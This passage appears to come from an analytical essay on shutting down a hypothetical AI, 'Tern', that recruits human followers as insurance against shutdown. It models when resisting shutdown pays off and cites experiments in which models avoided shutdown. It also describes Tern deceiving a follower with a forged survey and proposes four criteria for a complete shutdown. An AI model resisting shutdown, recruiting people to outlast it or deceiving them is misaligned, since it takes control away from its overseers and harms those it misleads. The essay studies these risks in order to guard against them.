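Followers also reduce Tern's reason to resist a shutdown. If Tern would lose 0.4 in other ways by resisting, resistance would be worthwhile when a shutdown meant losing 0.7, but not when it meant losing 0.3. A system with many followers could therefore be easier to switch off than one with none, and an operator would be wrong to take this cooperation as evidence of safety.

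Utility indifference would remove this incentive. Soares and colleagues show that an indifferent agent plans as though nobody will press the shutdown button, so it would not value followers as insurance. It would still recruit them if they helped while it was running.

The calculation assumes that Tern has a single goal. Thorstad criticises a similar step in arguments that AI systems will try to preserve themselves. He points out that an agent may have several goals, and that some, such as respect for human preferences, could outweigh the advantage of surviving. If Tern also cared about its operator's wishes, and the operator did not want it to build a movement, the 0.2 might not be enough reason to build one.

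Experiments on shutdown also do not show that current systems reason this way, and they provide no evidence about recruiting people. Thorstad discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which the three most capable of thirteen models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs to continue solving maths problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated this behaviour in three leading models by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down, so the resistance may have come partly from unclear instructions. *ShutdownMod* also finds that agents' stated reasons for not complying include doubts about a request's authority and giving priority to the task.

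An operator can reduce the incentive to recruit followers by making them less useful after a shutdown. If withdrawing Tern's instructions would lower the followers' chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2, recruiting them would be worth only 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.05 in advance. This would affect Tern's plans only if Tern expected the withdrawal.

### Four separate criteria

An operator can replace the question of whether a shutdown is complete with four separate questions: whether every process has stopped, whether anyone can restart the system, whether people have been released from its instructions, and what it has left behind.

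*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a procedure for shutting down processes when testing agents. The testing environment records all the work that each agent starts or delegates, and the agents cannot alter the records. A shutdown has to stop the agents under test, the agents supporting the evaluation, and any programs or tasks they have started. The environment then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. If the records are incomplete, the evaluators may have to interrupt unrelated work to be sure of stopping the right tasks. *Safe AI Evaluation* acknowledges that a shutdown can stop only activity still under the evaluator's control, which would exclude most of what followers do.

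To prevent a restart, the operator needs to account for backups and copies as well as the original weights. It can try to ensure that nobody runs any system from Tern's files, so that it doesn't have to decide whether such a system would be Tern. An operator that keeps the weights must also consider that it may later be persuaded to restart the system itself, as OpenAI was when users convinced it to bring back GPT-4o within days of first removing it.

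Withdrawing an instruction means telling the person who received it that it no longer stands, much as notice of a death ends a human proxy's authority. Rosa might more readily believe a message from Tern, but Tern would have to keep running long enough to send it and might use the opportunity to encourage her. The operator could avoid that risk by writing the message instead. The operator would meet the criterion once Rosa had received the message, even if she then chose to continue on her own behalf.

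The remaining effects will never disappear completely, so a workable criterion has to depend on what the operator does about them. The operator should look for harm that Tern caused, correct false statements and repair what it lawfully can. If Tern deceived Omar with a forged survey, for example, the operator should tell him that the survey was forged, but no correction is needed if Tern convinced him with accurate maps.

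The table applies these criteria to the original version of the case, in which the operator has stopped every process and deleted the weights but has not yet contacted anyone.

| Criterion | Rosa | Omar | The committee | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processes stopped | Met | Met | Met; Tern's seat is empty | Met, until he starts a new system |
| Restart prevented | Met; her drafts are not enough to run Tern | Met | Met, since the members hold no files | Not met; he has the memory files and prompts and is looking for a model |
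| Standing instructions withdrawn | Not met; she is still sending Tern's drafts | Nothing to withdraw; he makes his own plans | Met, unless Tern left the members tasks to do; the committee's own decisions stand | Not met if Tern asked him to keep the files; otherwise nothing to withdraw |
| Remaining effects dealt with | Not yet; the operator should check the letters she has sent and correct any errors | Not yet; the operator should tell him about any false evidence, and he can then decide whether to go on | Not yet; the operator should report any errors in Tern's evidence, and the members can vote again | Not yet; the operator can ask for the copies back and warn others that it has not approved a restart |
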